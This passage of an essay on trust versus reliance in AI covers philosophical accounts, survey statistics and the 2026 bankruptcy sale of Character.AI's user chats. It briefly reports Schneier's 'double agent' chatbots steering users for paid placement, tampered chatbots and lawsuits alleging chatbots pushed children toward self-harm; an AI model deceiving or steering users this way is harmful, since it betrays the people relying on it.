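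### AI as an impersonal system

On this view, someone who has an AI system translate a letter from a landlord relies on training data, engineers, tests, data centres and consumer law. The question of whether the system means well does not arise. Copies of a model are interchangeable, like ten-euro notes. *The Sanction of Authority* describes this general trust in AI. An essay on The Society Pages, a sociology website, extends Giddens's account to everyday technology that people can no longer fully understand, and AI is an obvious next case.

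The comparison leads to different predictions from the view that people trust AI as they trust each other. If users rely on a chatbot as they would on a person, a colder manner should make them rely on it less, even when its answers stay the same. If they rely on it as they would on an airline, its manner should matter much less than news of a failed test or a serious accident.

Aviation is a better comparison than money, however. A banknote is worth ten euros because people accept it as worth ten euros, so everybody else's reliance on it is an excellent reason to rely on it too. But if a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a drug, the dose is wrong however many people accept it. Other people's reliance on AI is at best indirect evidence that it works, since they might have noticed if it often failed.

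Zucker's categories further complicate the comparison with money and aviation. Many users have tried a chatbot hundreds of times and rely on it because of how it performed. This is process-based trust, which depends little on institutions. But a company can replace the model behind a familiar name, so a user's experience from last month may have been with a different system.

### Whether there are principles to have faith in

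The comparison with aviation is weaker when it comes to what Giddens calls principles, meaning technical knowledge. A structural engineer can explain why a staircase holds and calculate what load would break it. The developers of a large language model know how they trained it, but they cannot fully explain why it gives one answer and not another. Giddens's householder has faith in knowledge that experts already have, but much of the equivalent knowledge about chatbots may not exist yet.

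De Filippi and colleagues mention this lack of interpretability among the concerns machine learning raises for trust and confidence. It matters because, in their earlier account of software, people who understand an ordinary program's code can in theory predict its output for any input. The better they can predict it, the less they need to trust the program's developers. Nobody gains that ability by reading the billions of numbers that make up a language model.

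This objection casts doubt on whether people's faith in AI is reasonable, but it does not refute the view as a description of their attitudes. Giddens's definition requires faith that the principles are correct, and people can have that faith even when the principles are wrong or missing, as patients once did with bloodletting. His remarks on schooling suggest how such faith could arise with AI. People who have learned to respect technical knowledge in general may extend that respect to a chatbot simply because it is a product of advanced engineering.

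Here Giddens does not require complete understanding. He accepts that luck plays some part in every expert skill, and he thinks expert systems provide guarantees through impersonal tests and public criticism. Medicine often relies on such checks where theory is limited. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a full account of how they cause unconsciousness, because trials and long experience show which doses are safe. Developers who cannot explain a model could likewise test it thoroughly and publish the results for others to criticise.

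Testing alone, however, justifies less confidence than testing combined with theory. Suppose testers put 3,000 randomly chosen questions to a model and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were one in a thousand, they would have had only about a 5% chance of finding none, so they have good evidence that the rate is lower. But that evidence covers only that version of the model and questions like those in the test. Engineers can use the theory of structures to work out how a bridge will bear a load it has never carried. Testers of a language model have much less basis for predicting how it will handle a new kind of request.

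Reasonable reliance on AI is therefore more like that of Simmel's farmer than that of Giddens's householder. The farmer can expect a crop without knowing any plant physiology, if this year's conditions resemble last year's. Reasonable reliance on AI also depends more on the people in charge. Bitcoin's code and mathematics are open to anyone, but its users still needed a few miners to act well in 2013. Where outsiders can check less, they depend more on developers to test their models carefully and report the results honestly. Giddens thought a passenger could mostly ignore good intentions of this kind.

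## The view that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Many philosophers think that people can rely on AI systems, often with good reason, but cannot trust them. They reserve trust for relationships in which one party could betray the other, and they think an AI system cannot betray anyone. They would say that an airline passenger who gives no thought to anyone's intentions only relies on the airline, though Giddens would call this trust.

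### Betrayal and disappointment

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier explains the difference between reliance and trust with a story about Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed them. They depended only on his habits, whereas people who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill towards them.

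People can continue to rely on others after they have stopped trusting them. Baier imagines a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go keep buying, and they count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. They may also count on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. They trust him only if they also depend on him to want his customers to be safe. Baier notes that people often combine trust with other kinds of reliance.

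As a first approximation, Annette Baier defines trust as accepting that another person could show ill will, or a lack of goodwill, without expecting them to. But people expect more than goodwill from those they trust. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple may mean well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way because the parents left him in charge of the child, not the decor. Trusting someone also means giving them some discretion and counting on them to recognize its limits.

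### Goodwill, answerability and commitment

Most philosophers of trust accept Baier's contrast but disagree about what trust adds to reliance. Relying on someone's goodwill is not enough, because a con man relies on his victim's kindness without trusting her. Richard Holton, who raised this objection in 1994, proposed that trusting someone involves relying on them and being ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they succeed. He called this taking a "participant stance", an idea from P. F. Strawson. It means treating others as answerable for what they do, so that it makes sense to resent or thank them. A climber whose rope snaps has nobody to resent, unless someone made it badly or failed to check it.

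Holton's best-known example is a drama class in which students close their eyes and let themselves fall, relying on the others to catch them. A student can decide to fall without being convinced that the others will catch them. If this counts as trust, then trusting people involves more than predicting what they will do.

Karen Jones kept goodwill in her account of trust and concluded that only things with wills can be trusted. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes her 1996 remark that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". She counted firms and government bodies as having wills, so a user could trust the company behind a chatbot. Her view also allows for trust in an AI system with a will, if one ever exists.

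For Katherine Hawley, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, whatever their motives. If a colleague always brings too much lunch because they misjudge quantities, and you eat what is left over, you rely on the colleague but have no grounds for complaint when nothing is left. If the two of you had agreed to eat together and the colleague forgot your lunch, you could reasonably feel betrayed. Hawley's account explains how a client can trust a solicitor who plainly dislikes him. It also rules out trusting a shelf, which has made no commitment to hold up a vase. Hawley doubted that even organisations are proper objects of trust, so on her view a user who redirects their trust from the chatbot to the company may still be making a mistake.

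### The argument applied to AI

With these differences set aside, the argument against trusting AI has three premises and a conclusion.

1. It makes sense to trust something only if it could betray the person relying on it, and not merely disappoint them.
2. Only something that has a will or commitments of its own, and is answerable for what it does, could betray anyone.
3. AI systems have no will or commitments of their own and are not answerable for what they do.
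4. It therefore makes sense to rely on AI systems, but not to trust them.

The words "makes sense" matter because someone can be ready to feel betrayed by a chatbot, or can wrongly believe that it has made a commitment. On Holton's and Hawley's accounts, this person does trust the chatbot, but mistakenly, as a husband can be jealous of a rival who does not exist. The argument is about what trust properly is, so surveys in which people say they trust AI, or describe it as sincere, do not refute it by themselves.

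Such evidence is still relevant. Philosophers support the first two premises with cases like Kant's neighbours, and these cases persuade only because readers share the reaction. If most people felt betrayed by objects and stood by the feeling after thinking it over, it would be harder to insist that only answerable beings can betray.

Mark Ryan applied the argument to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), when the European Union's expert group was promoting "trustworthy AI". He distinguishes rational, affective and normative accounts of trust. On rational accounts, trusting something means predicting from its past performance that it will do as expected. AI can meet that standard, but Ryan considers it a standard for reliance, not trust. Affective accounts require goodwill, which AI lacks because it has no emotions. Normative accounts require a party that others can hold responsible, and he argues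 that AI is not one. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy would divert responsibility from the people who develop and use it. This is a separate argument that depends on how people assign blame, which conceptual analysis cannot settle.

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Joshua Hatherley similarly argued that patients can rely on a diagnostic system but cannot trust it, and that trust between patients and doctors may suffer if the system takes over decisions. If a doctor passes on the system's verdict and can neither explain nor overrule it, the patient may trust the doctor as much as before, but less of the patient's care depends on the doctor's judgment.

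In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance*, Julien Wacquez and colleagues list four conditions for interpersonal trust and find that robots meet none of them. Trust must be a mutual engagement, the trusted party must be able to betray the truster, the truster must submit to the other's judgement, and each must be able to make claims on how the other behaves. They remark that it would be odd to tell a robot to treat you as you deserve. A sociologist could conclude that researchers who study trust in robots are making a "category error".

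Some of these conditions are too strict. Baier allows for trust that the trusted person knows nothing about, which is hardly a mutual engagement. Wacquez and colleagues say that betrayal involves self-interest and an intention to harm, but for Baier a lack of goodwill is enough, and a babysitter who forgets the child out of indifference has surely betrayed the parents. Chatbots come closest to meeting the condition that the person who trusts submits to another's judgement. Wacquez and colleagues quote Lars Hertzberg, who wrote that people who rely look down from above and remain the judge, while those who trust look up from below and learn from others what the world is like. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar illness, and cannot check the answer, is in the second position.

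### Three replies

Alon Jacovi and colleagues reject the first premise, that trust makes sense only where betrayal is possible. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they say that a user trusts an AI system when the user accepts being vulnerable to its actions and believes that it will keep to some contract. The contract is a stated or implied standard of behaviour, for example that a translation tool will preserve the meaning of a text. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping to it, and a user's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. So if the tool became worse and broke the contract, but the user's trust stayed the same, that trust was probably unwarranted.

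Jacovi and colleagues draw on Hawley's account of trust, but the AI system they describe has not agreed to anything. People set the standard, and the system either meets it or does not. A defender of the view that AI can be relied on but not trusted can say that they have described well-founded reliance and called it trust. Some philosophers would accept that use of the word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that things will turn out as expected, from affective trust, which includes the expectation that the other party ought to prove dependable. He counts both as genuine trust, but only affective trust can end in betrayal. If he is right, the dispute is partly about the word "trust" and partly about whether it is ever appropriate to resent an AI system or to accept its apology as a genuine one.

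C. Thi Nguyen denies the second premise, that only something answerable can betray. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), he describes a form of trust in which people rely on something while putting questions about its reliability out of mind. A climber who trusts a rope climbs without wondering whether it will hold. People have to trust many things this way, including search engines and online calendars, because nobody has time to question everything. They make these things part of how they think and act, much like their own memory. When a calendar loses an appointment without warning, its owner can feel betrayed, as people do when their memory fails.

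Nguyen presents this as another form of trust, alongside trust in people, and it describes how many people use AI. But it is closer to confidence in Luhmann's sense than to the trust of parents who have doubts about a new babysitter and hire her anyway. Those parents are still asking whether they can rely on her, a question that Nguyen's truster has put aside. The kind of betrayal is also different, because people betrayed by their memory do not think it owes them an explanation. Someone who holds that AI can be relied on but not trusted could therefore accept everything Nguyen says about ropes and calendars and still keep the second premise for betrayal in Holton's sense. Wacquez and colleagues take a position close to Nguyen's when they suggest that research on robots should study trust as an unreflective way of engaging with the world.

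In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp challenge the third premise. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and argue that artefacts have obligations because they have functions. An artefact's design function is what its maker intended it to do. Its etiological function is the effect that explains why things of its kind continue to exist, just as hearts exist because they pump blood. The two can differ, as when a company designs a chatbot to answer questions well but keeps it running because it holds users' attention. Each function would then set its own norm, and the chatbot could satisfy one by violating the other.

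Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, doubt that a tool can have commitments or obligations in the sense that trustworthiness requires. A kitchen knife supports their doubt, since a blunt knife fails to cut as it ought to but has not wronged the cook. An AI system's function likewise gives a standard for judging whether the system works properly, but it does not seem to give the user a claim against the system itself, which is what answerability adds.

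### Honesty in AI systems

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues extend the distinction between trust and reliance to honesty, which several AI developers and researchers now treat as a goal. They first argue that honesty is more than saying what one believes. In one of their examples, St Athanasius is rowing on a river when his persecutors approach and ask where the traitor Athanasius is. He replies, "Not far away", and rows past. His answer is true, but it misleads them. They define an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person objective reasons to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together.

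If honesty depends on trust, and trusting something means treating it as a person, then only systems that can appropriately be treated as persons can be honest or dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues ask whether developers' plans are consistent, and take no position on whether an AI system could be a person. Anthropic's constitution for its chatbot Claude discusses Claude much as one would a person, so it can consistently call for honesty. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" whose safety depends on its not being an agent. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that such a system could be reliable, as a calculator is, but not honest, so its designers cannot also cite honesty as a reason to think it safe.

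This is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the word, but researchers can avoid the problem by defining honesty more narrowly. Owain Evans and colleagues did this in 2021 when they called an AI honest if it believes what it states. Engineers could try to test for that without deciding whether anyone should trust the system. But a system that was honest only in this sense could still answer as Athanasius did, and its users would be wrong to expect more of it because it is called honest.

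### Whether objects can betray

Experiments on safety products offer some evidence that people feel betrayed by things. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes the best-known one, which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff published in 2003. Participants chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With one airbag, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% risk of dying. With the other, the risk was 1%, plus a 0.01% risk that the force of the airbag would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived.

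Koehler and Gershoff asked people to choose between two airbags. In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers would die with the first and 101 with the second, including one killed by the airbag itself. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first. When the choice was simply between risks of 2% and 1.01%, with no question of betrayal, people preferred the smaller risk, so the participants had not misunderstood the figures. Studies with vaccines and smoke alarms had similar results. Koehler and Gershoff called this betrayal aversion, and reasoned that people trust safety products to protect them even though an airbag cannot promise anything.

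Later experiments suggest that the reaction is partly emotional. In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff (2011) found that more people chose the safer product when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action, when the researchers added positive imagery or showed the risks visually, and when participants were choosing for somebody else. The last result is hard to explain if participants had made a considered judgement about betrayal, because an airbag killing a friend is as much a betrayal as an airbag killing the participant.

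It is also unclear whom or what the participants thought would betray them. Newsday reports a version in which the researchers attributed the small extra risk to other factors that might make the airbag inflate too forcefully, not to the airbag itself. Most people then chose the safer car. The cause of the danger clearly mattered, but this version cleared both the airbag and the manufacturer, so it cannot show which one people had held responsible. Other evidence that Aimone and colleagues cite suggests that participants had people in mind. People rated treason by a military officer as a worse betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor, because the officer has a duty to protect. Customers who feel betrayed by poor service may retaliate against the firm with bad reviews and complaints, or mistreat its staff.

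An experiment could test whether people are reacting to the object or to its maker by using protection that nobody made, such as a natural cave that shelters hikers from lightning but has a tiny chance of collapsing on them. If people avoided the cave as they avoid the airbag, they would be reacting to the object, or at least to the irony of being killed by their protection. If they did not, the aversion to airbags would look more like anger at manufacturers.

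Games played for money compare people and chance more cleanly. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people were generally less willing to take a risk when the outcome depended on another player's trustworthiness than when it depended on chance, even with the same odds and payoffs. Aimone and colleagues measured this difference for individuals. Each of their 56 students could take a safe $10 or gamble on an even split, which another player might refuse to give. In a second version, chance decided instead of the other player. On average, students required at least a 53.5% chance of an even split to gamble on a person, and 49.4% to gamble on chance.

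The students differed widely around that average. About 45% demanded better odds when the outcome depended on a person than when it depended on chance, 32% did the reverse, and the rest made no distinction. If an AI system took the other player's place, the odds people demanded would show whether they regard it more as a person or as a lottery, but not which of the two it is.

The argument against trusting AI weakens the case for reacting to AI as these participants did to airbags. *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005) defends the choice of the more dangerous car against the charge that people are misapplying a moral rule of thumb. That defence is easier to accept if betrayal by an airbag is a wrong in addition to the death it causes. If only answerable beings can betray, the airbag does no such wrong, and the main reason left for choosing the more dangerous car is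 to punish the manufacturer. That choice would lead to 99 more deaths in 10,000 serious accidents. A patient who refuses a diagnostic tool that halves the risk of a fatal mistake, because the tool very occasionally causes one of its own, would be making much the same choice.

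## The view that AI combines a personal manner with an impersonal system

On the fourth view, AI is distinctive because it combines a personal manner with an impersonal system. When a passenger asks an airline's chatbot about a cancelled flight, it apologises as a clerk would, although it works like a booking system. People respond to the personal manner, but what happens to them depends on a company, its software and the rules it works under. This view is compatible with much of the other three, but adds that the manner leads people to misjudge the system.

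### Access points

At what Giddens called access points, people meet an impersonal system through another person, such as a bank clerk or a flight attendant. Airline passengers cannot inspect the engines, so they judge the airline partly by how calm the crew seem, although their safety depends on the system. In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens suggests that the crew's relaxed cheerfulness probably reassures passengers as much as air safety statistics would. A doctor's solemn manner and a judge's gravity work in a similar way.

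He thinks people at access points want reassurance about both the individual in front of them and the expertise behind that individual, which they cannot check. Professionals reassure them partly by keeping some of their work out of sight. Hospital patients, for example, would be less at ease if they knew about every mistake on the wards. A bad encounter can make people cynical about a whole system, or lead them to leave it if they can.

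Passengers have some reason to judge an airline by its crew, because the crew know what a normal flight is like and are on the same plane. If, hypothetically, crews look frightened on half of all dangerous flights and on one safe flight in a hundred, a calm crew roughly halves the odds that the flight is dangerous. Their calm is weaker evidence if the airline has trained them to smile whatever happens, but it is still evidence. A chatbot doesn't share its user's risk, and if it sounds equally assured when it is right and when it is wrong, its tone is no evidence of whether it is right.

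### Schneier's argument

Schneier set out the fullest version of this view in 2023. He distinguishes interpersonal trust from what he calls social trust, which is the expectation that strangers and organisations will be reliable and predictable even though people do not know their motives. For example, someone who needs to get a parcel across town can ask a friend or pay the post office. Morals and reputation keep the friend honest, while laws and security technologies keep the post office reliable. Only the second arrangement can grow into a worldwide delivery service. Social trust is close to what Luhmann calls confidence, but Schneier classifies cases by what makes the other party behave well, while Luhmann classifies them by whether the person relying on that party had a choice.

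He then argues that people confuse the two kinds of trust because they use one word for both. They think of companies as friends rather than services, and companies encourage this mistake with mascots and chatty social media accounts.

Schneier argues that AI makes the mistake easier because people assume that things are the same on the inside as on the surface. This is a good rule with human beings, and it does little harm with a government office, which both looks and is bureaucratic. But an AI system has "a fully relational interface", meaning that it talks like a person, with "an equally fully systemic implementation" behind it. He thinks the gap between the two is wider than in anything people have dealt with before.

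Schneier's last step is to argue that companies gain from the confusion. A chatbot may recommend a hotel because it suits the user, or because the hotel pays the chatbot's developer. He calls such services "double agents" and expects their friendly conversation to hide the second reason. Developers could have made AI look more like a search engine, so he regards its human manner as a design choice that serves their interests. He concludes that governments should regulate the companies rather than the AIs, and suggests legal duties like those that require doctors and lawyers to act in the interests of their patients and clients.

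When Schneier restated the argument in a 2025 talk, he gave more weight to hacking. An honest company may still offer a chatbot that a criminal or a foreign government has tampered with. The user could not detect the tampering from the chatbot's manner, which would be as pleasant as before.

The step about the word "trust" is the weakest in the argument. People say that they love their children and that they love cheese, and seldom confuse the two senses. The argument hardly needs this step, because a human-sounding voice could mislead even people whose language had separate words for each kind of trust.

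Schneier's claim about motives needs more evidence than he gives. He has good examples of companies that profit from surveillance and paid placement, but none of a company earning more because users take its chatbot for a friend. Companies may also have chosen the human manner because conversation is an easy way to operate complicated software. That would not fully excuse them, since they can profit from a confusion they never planned. Schneier's prediction that people would think of AI as a friend by default also went too far for at least one widely used chatbot. In the conversations with Claude that Shao and colleagues classified, most users directed it as they would a tool. His argument fits companion chatbots much better.

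### A chatbot in place of a clerk

Companies combined a personal manner with an impersonal system before AI. A call-centre worker who reads from a script delivers the company's words, and a flight attendant may smile because company policy requires it. But these workers are people separate from the company. When a chatbot takes over the job, there is no separate person at the access point.

Suppose a bank wants to sell its elderly customers an unsuitable investment. If clerks sell it, the bank has to persuade or pressure all of them. Many may go along with it, especially if they earn commission, but any of them can refuse to sell it to a customer who is plainly confused, or tell a regulator that the product is doing harm, and each may later have to answer for what they did. A single clerk who talks to a newspaper can end the scheme. If a chatbot sells the investment, the bank can reach every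 customer by changing the chatbot's instructions once.

Chatbots refuse some requests, and a developer could train one to warn customers or pass on complaints about a product. These safeguards would be worth having, but they would be part of the system they were meant to check, and the company could remove them. The bank would still employ engineers and lawyers who could object, but they would never meet the customer or see the customer's confusion.

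A clerk at the access point may be a safeguard, but not a dependable one. For years, banks in Britain used branch staff to sell payment protection insurance to customers who could never have claimed on it. A chatbot may even have an advantage over a clerk, because it can leave a complete record of what it told each customer that an inspector could read.

### The sale of Character.AI

Complete records also carry a risk, as users of Character.AI discovered in late 2026. Former Google researchers founded the company in 2021. Its users create characters with distinct personalities and talk to them. Some characters posed as therapists or physicians. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the company also faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm.

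Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. The company said in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license substantially all its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims. In mid-November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $10 million for the platform. The offer depended on a court order transferring users' chats without their further consent, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. The firm was one day old when Character.AI picked it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*.

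The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected on 23 November to a proposed sale covering the chat histories of more than 21 million American Character.AI accounts, including over 2.1 million registered by minors (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information. Under the proposed terms, however, the buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policies or delete data when users asked, and could sell the data again. Users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The records linked each chat to a profile and an IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user.

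Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash according to The News International. The company gave the terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). User information will transfer with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of under-18s will not transfer. Character.AI says it is not selling user data to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep running the service. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for assets that include a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both deals need approval from the bankruptcy court, which plans to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

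Leaving out minors' accounts meets part of the objection the attorneys general filed before the auction, but children who gave a false age may still be among the adult accounts. For adult users, it is unclear from the announcement whether the buyer must honour deletion requests or may sell the chats later. Whether this is called a sale of data makes little difference, since a firm that buys the platform to run it also acquires the conversations.

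A human therapist whose clinic went bankrupt could object to handing over the notes, and would have a licence to lose. The "therapist" on Character.AI had no standing to object and no licence to lose. A user's secrets could reach strangers without the character disclosing them, because the company kept the record and had creditors. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement by Maryland's attorney general that children "trusted these chatbots" with their innermost thoughts, although it was the company that had promised not to sell the data.

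The number of users who made this mistake is unknown. The attorneys general describe what people disclosed but not what they believed about privacy, and some users surely knew that the company stored their chats. This sort of sale can also happen without a personal manner. When 23andMe, which sold saliva-based genetic tests, went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data also passed to a new owner. If the personal manner made a difference at Character.AI, it probably affected how much people were willing to say.

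### Questionnaires on human-like and system-like trust

If AI combines a personal manner with an impersonal system, people might hold two attitudes towards it at once, and researchers have tried to measure both. The usual measures go back to Nancy Lankton, Harrison McKnight and John Tripp, who in 2015 distinguished human-like from system-like trust in technology. Human-like trust consists of beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity, as in Mayer and colleagues' model of trust at work. System-like trust consists of beliefs about functionality, helpfulness and reliability. Lankton and colleagues found that human-like beliefs had more influence for technologies that people saw as more like a person, such as Facebook, and system-like beliefs had more influence for database software.

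Pitts and Motamedi (2025) applied the distinction to chatbots in *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, using statements adapted from McKnight's earlier scales. They showed students at one American university a short video about ChatGPT and asked how much they agreed with statements such as "An AI chatbot would be honest in conversations" (human-like) and "An AI chatbot would be a reliable learning aid" (system-like). They analysed the answers of 229 students. They expected human-like trust to matter more than system-like trust for all four outcomes they measured.

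The results are path coefficients. A coefficient of 0.5 means that, among students with the same score on one kind of trust, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the other kind tended to score half a standard deviation higher on the outcome.

| Outcome | Human-like trust | System-like trust |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting to enjoy learning with a chatbot | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Willingness to depend on it | 0.54 | 0.38 |
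| Intention to use it | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.71 |
| Finding it useful | 0.27 | 0.62 |

Only the result for willingness to depend matched the prediction. Students' plans to use a chatbot were associated with how well they thought it worked as a tool, and had almost no further association with their opinion of its honesty and goodwill. Pitts and Motamedi conclude that trust in AI is a distinct form of trust that draws on both trust in people and trust in technology.

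Although the coefficient for human-like trust is only 0.06, students with more human-like trust did intend to use chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.64. The coefficient is small because human-like and system-like trust were correlated at 0.82, and system-like trust had the stronger correlation with intention, at 0.76. With two predictors, the coefficient for human-like trust is (0.64 − 0.76 × 0.82) / (1 − 0.82²), or about 0.06 with the unrounded figures. In a sample of 229, chance could move the correlation of 0.64 to 0.70, which would raise the coefficient to about 0.23. The individual coefficients are therefore less exact than they look, although the gap between 0.06 and 0.71 is too wide to attribute to chance.

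A correlation of 0.82 also means that the two measures share about two-thirds of their variation. Pitts and Motamedi acknowledge that, by the usual statistical test, the students' answers did not show two distinct kinds of trust. They suggest that the human qualities of chatbots may make the two harder to separate. The wording of the survey probably contributes, since few students can have seen much difference between "a competent and effective assistant", which counts towards human-like trust, and having "the capability to provide the assistance I require", which counts towards system-like trust.

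*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study that separated the attitudes more cleanly. The researchers surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States on 72 statements to see which answers went together, then tested the 22 statements they kept on a second sample of 1,426. The answers fell into four groups, which they named affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. Affective trust includes statements such as "AI is my close friend", so its wording overlaps little with that of competence trust. The correlation between the two was 0.59, well below the 0.82 among the students.

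Sun and colleagues then sorted the second sample into six types of user. More than half (54%) scored high on all three kinds of trust and low on perceived risk. Only 6% were "rational trusters", who thought AI competent and well-meaning but felt no closeness to it. So most people who trusted AI's competence also felt close to it. Another 4% scored high on all three kinds of trust but also agreed with statements that AI is deceptive or risky.

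Schneier would expect the first pattern, in which warmth goes with a low sense of risk. The survey cannot show that the warmth came first, because people who see little risk may feel free to grow fond of a chatbot. Some respondents may also agree with any favourable statement about AI. The participants came from online panels, so the 54% is weak evidence about the general public.

One of the statements on benevolence and integrity is about being able to confide in AI and know that it "would not discuss my concerns with others". A Character.AI user could have agreed with this and been right about the character, but the conversation could still have passed to a new owner. Sun and colleagues interpret this group of statements as a sign of institutional trust, but none of the statements mentions the company that runs the AI, a regulator or the law. The system-like statements in the student survey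 are also about whether a chatbot works well, not whether the arrangements behind it are sound. So neither study measures confidence in an impersonal system as Giddens described it.

Both studies also rely on self-reports collected at a single time. Using chatbots every day may have led students to think them reliable, rather than the other way around. People who intend to use a chatbot may not end up using it, and those who do may not follow its advice or tell it secrets.

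If the court approves the sale of Character.AI, it may provide some evidence about how users behave. The characters will presumably talk as they did before, but under a different owner. Users who know about the sale will probably keep confiding in a character if they relied on its manner, and say less or leave if they relied on the company's promise.

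## Whether people who rely on AI have a choice

People can delete a companion chatbot they no longer trust, but a defendant who distrusts a risk score cannot ask for a judge who ignores it. If Luhmann is right, people who lose trust in AI will use it less, while those who lose confidence in it will carry on as before but feel alienated.

Surveys often find heavy use of AI together with low trust. People may use something they distrust because it is convenient and its mistakes do them little harm. The survey findings also look like failed confidence in Luhmann's sense, but convenience and low stakes could explain them more simply, without his concept.

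### Trust and use among the public

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, and the one bidt cites for rising use and falling trust since 2022. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found that 66% intentionally used AI regularly, 72% accepted its use and 54% were wary of trusting it or unsure. The other 46% were willing to trust AI. Even if all of them used it regularly, another 20% of respondents must have done so without being willing to trust it.

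But regular use was also higher where trust was higher. In emerging economies, 57% of people trusted AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies.

More recent figures come from three series of American polls by Quinnipiac University (2026), the research organisation NORC (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026), and AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that NORC runs with the Associated Press.

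| Poll | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 and March 2026 | Think they can trust information from AI most or almost all of the time: 22%, then 21% | Have used AI tools to research topics they are curious about: 37%, then 51% |
| NORC, April and November 2025 | "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Some or a lot: 50% (asked in November only) | "How often do you use AI for personal activities in your everyday life?" Daily: 15%, then 21%. Never: 51%, then 38% |
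| AP-NORC, 2024 and 2026 | Confidence in AI-generated information improved | Use AI chatbots daily: 6%, then 11% |

None of the three surveys shows use rising while trust in AI's answers falls. Trust stayed flat in Quinnipiac's polling and rose in AP-NORC's. Quinnipiac's question about use is also a poor measure of whether people have stopped using AI, because it asks whether they have ever used it for something. Someone who tried a chatbot, lost trust in it and stopped using it still counts as a user.

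NORC's question about frequency avoids this problem. In its survey, 80% of daily users, 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used AI in their personal lives said they had some or a lot of trust in AI. Combining these figures with the size of each group shows that about 60% of people with little or no trust never used AI in their personal lives, compared with about 15% of those with at least some trust. Among people with no trust at all, about four in five never used it.

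So most people who deeply distrust AI avoid it when they can, as one would expect if private use is largely a choice. However, many of them may never have trusted AI, and NORC suggests that using it also builds confidence. A better test would follow the same people before and after they lost trust.

Polls also show signs of alienation, close to what Luhmann predicts for people who lose confidence in something they cannot leave. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% in a year, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

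The details fit less well. In both years, only 5% said that AI's leaders represented their interests, while the share who said they didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. People seem to have formed a bad opinion of those leaders without first having a good one. They can also hold that opinion and still find the product useful. Gillespie and colleagues similarly found that people were more sceptical of AI's safety and effects on society than of its technical ability.

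### Software developers

The pattern that Luhmann's account of confidence predicts is clearest among programmers. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), a review of the programming website's annual surveys, reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Meanwhile, trust in the accuracy of AI's output fell from 43% to 33% between 2024 and 2025, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) reports that distrust rose from 31% to 46%.

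Stack Overflow later noted, when discussing students' answers, that the 2025 survey had added a neutral option. That could explain some of the fall in trust, but it is unlikely to explain the rise in distrust, since a neutral option should draw answers away from both trust and distrust.

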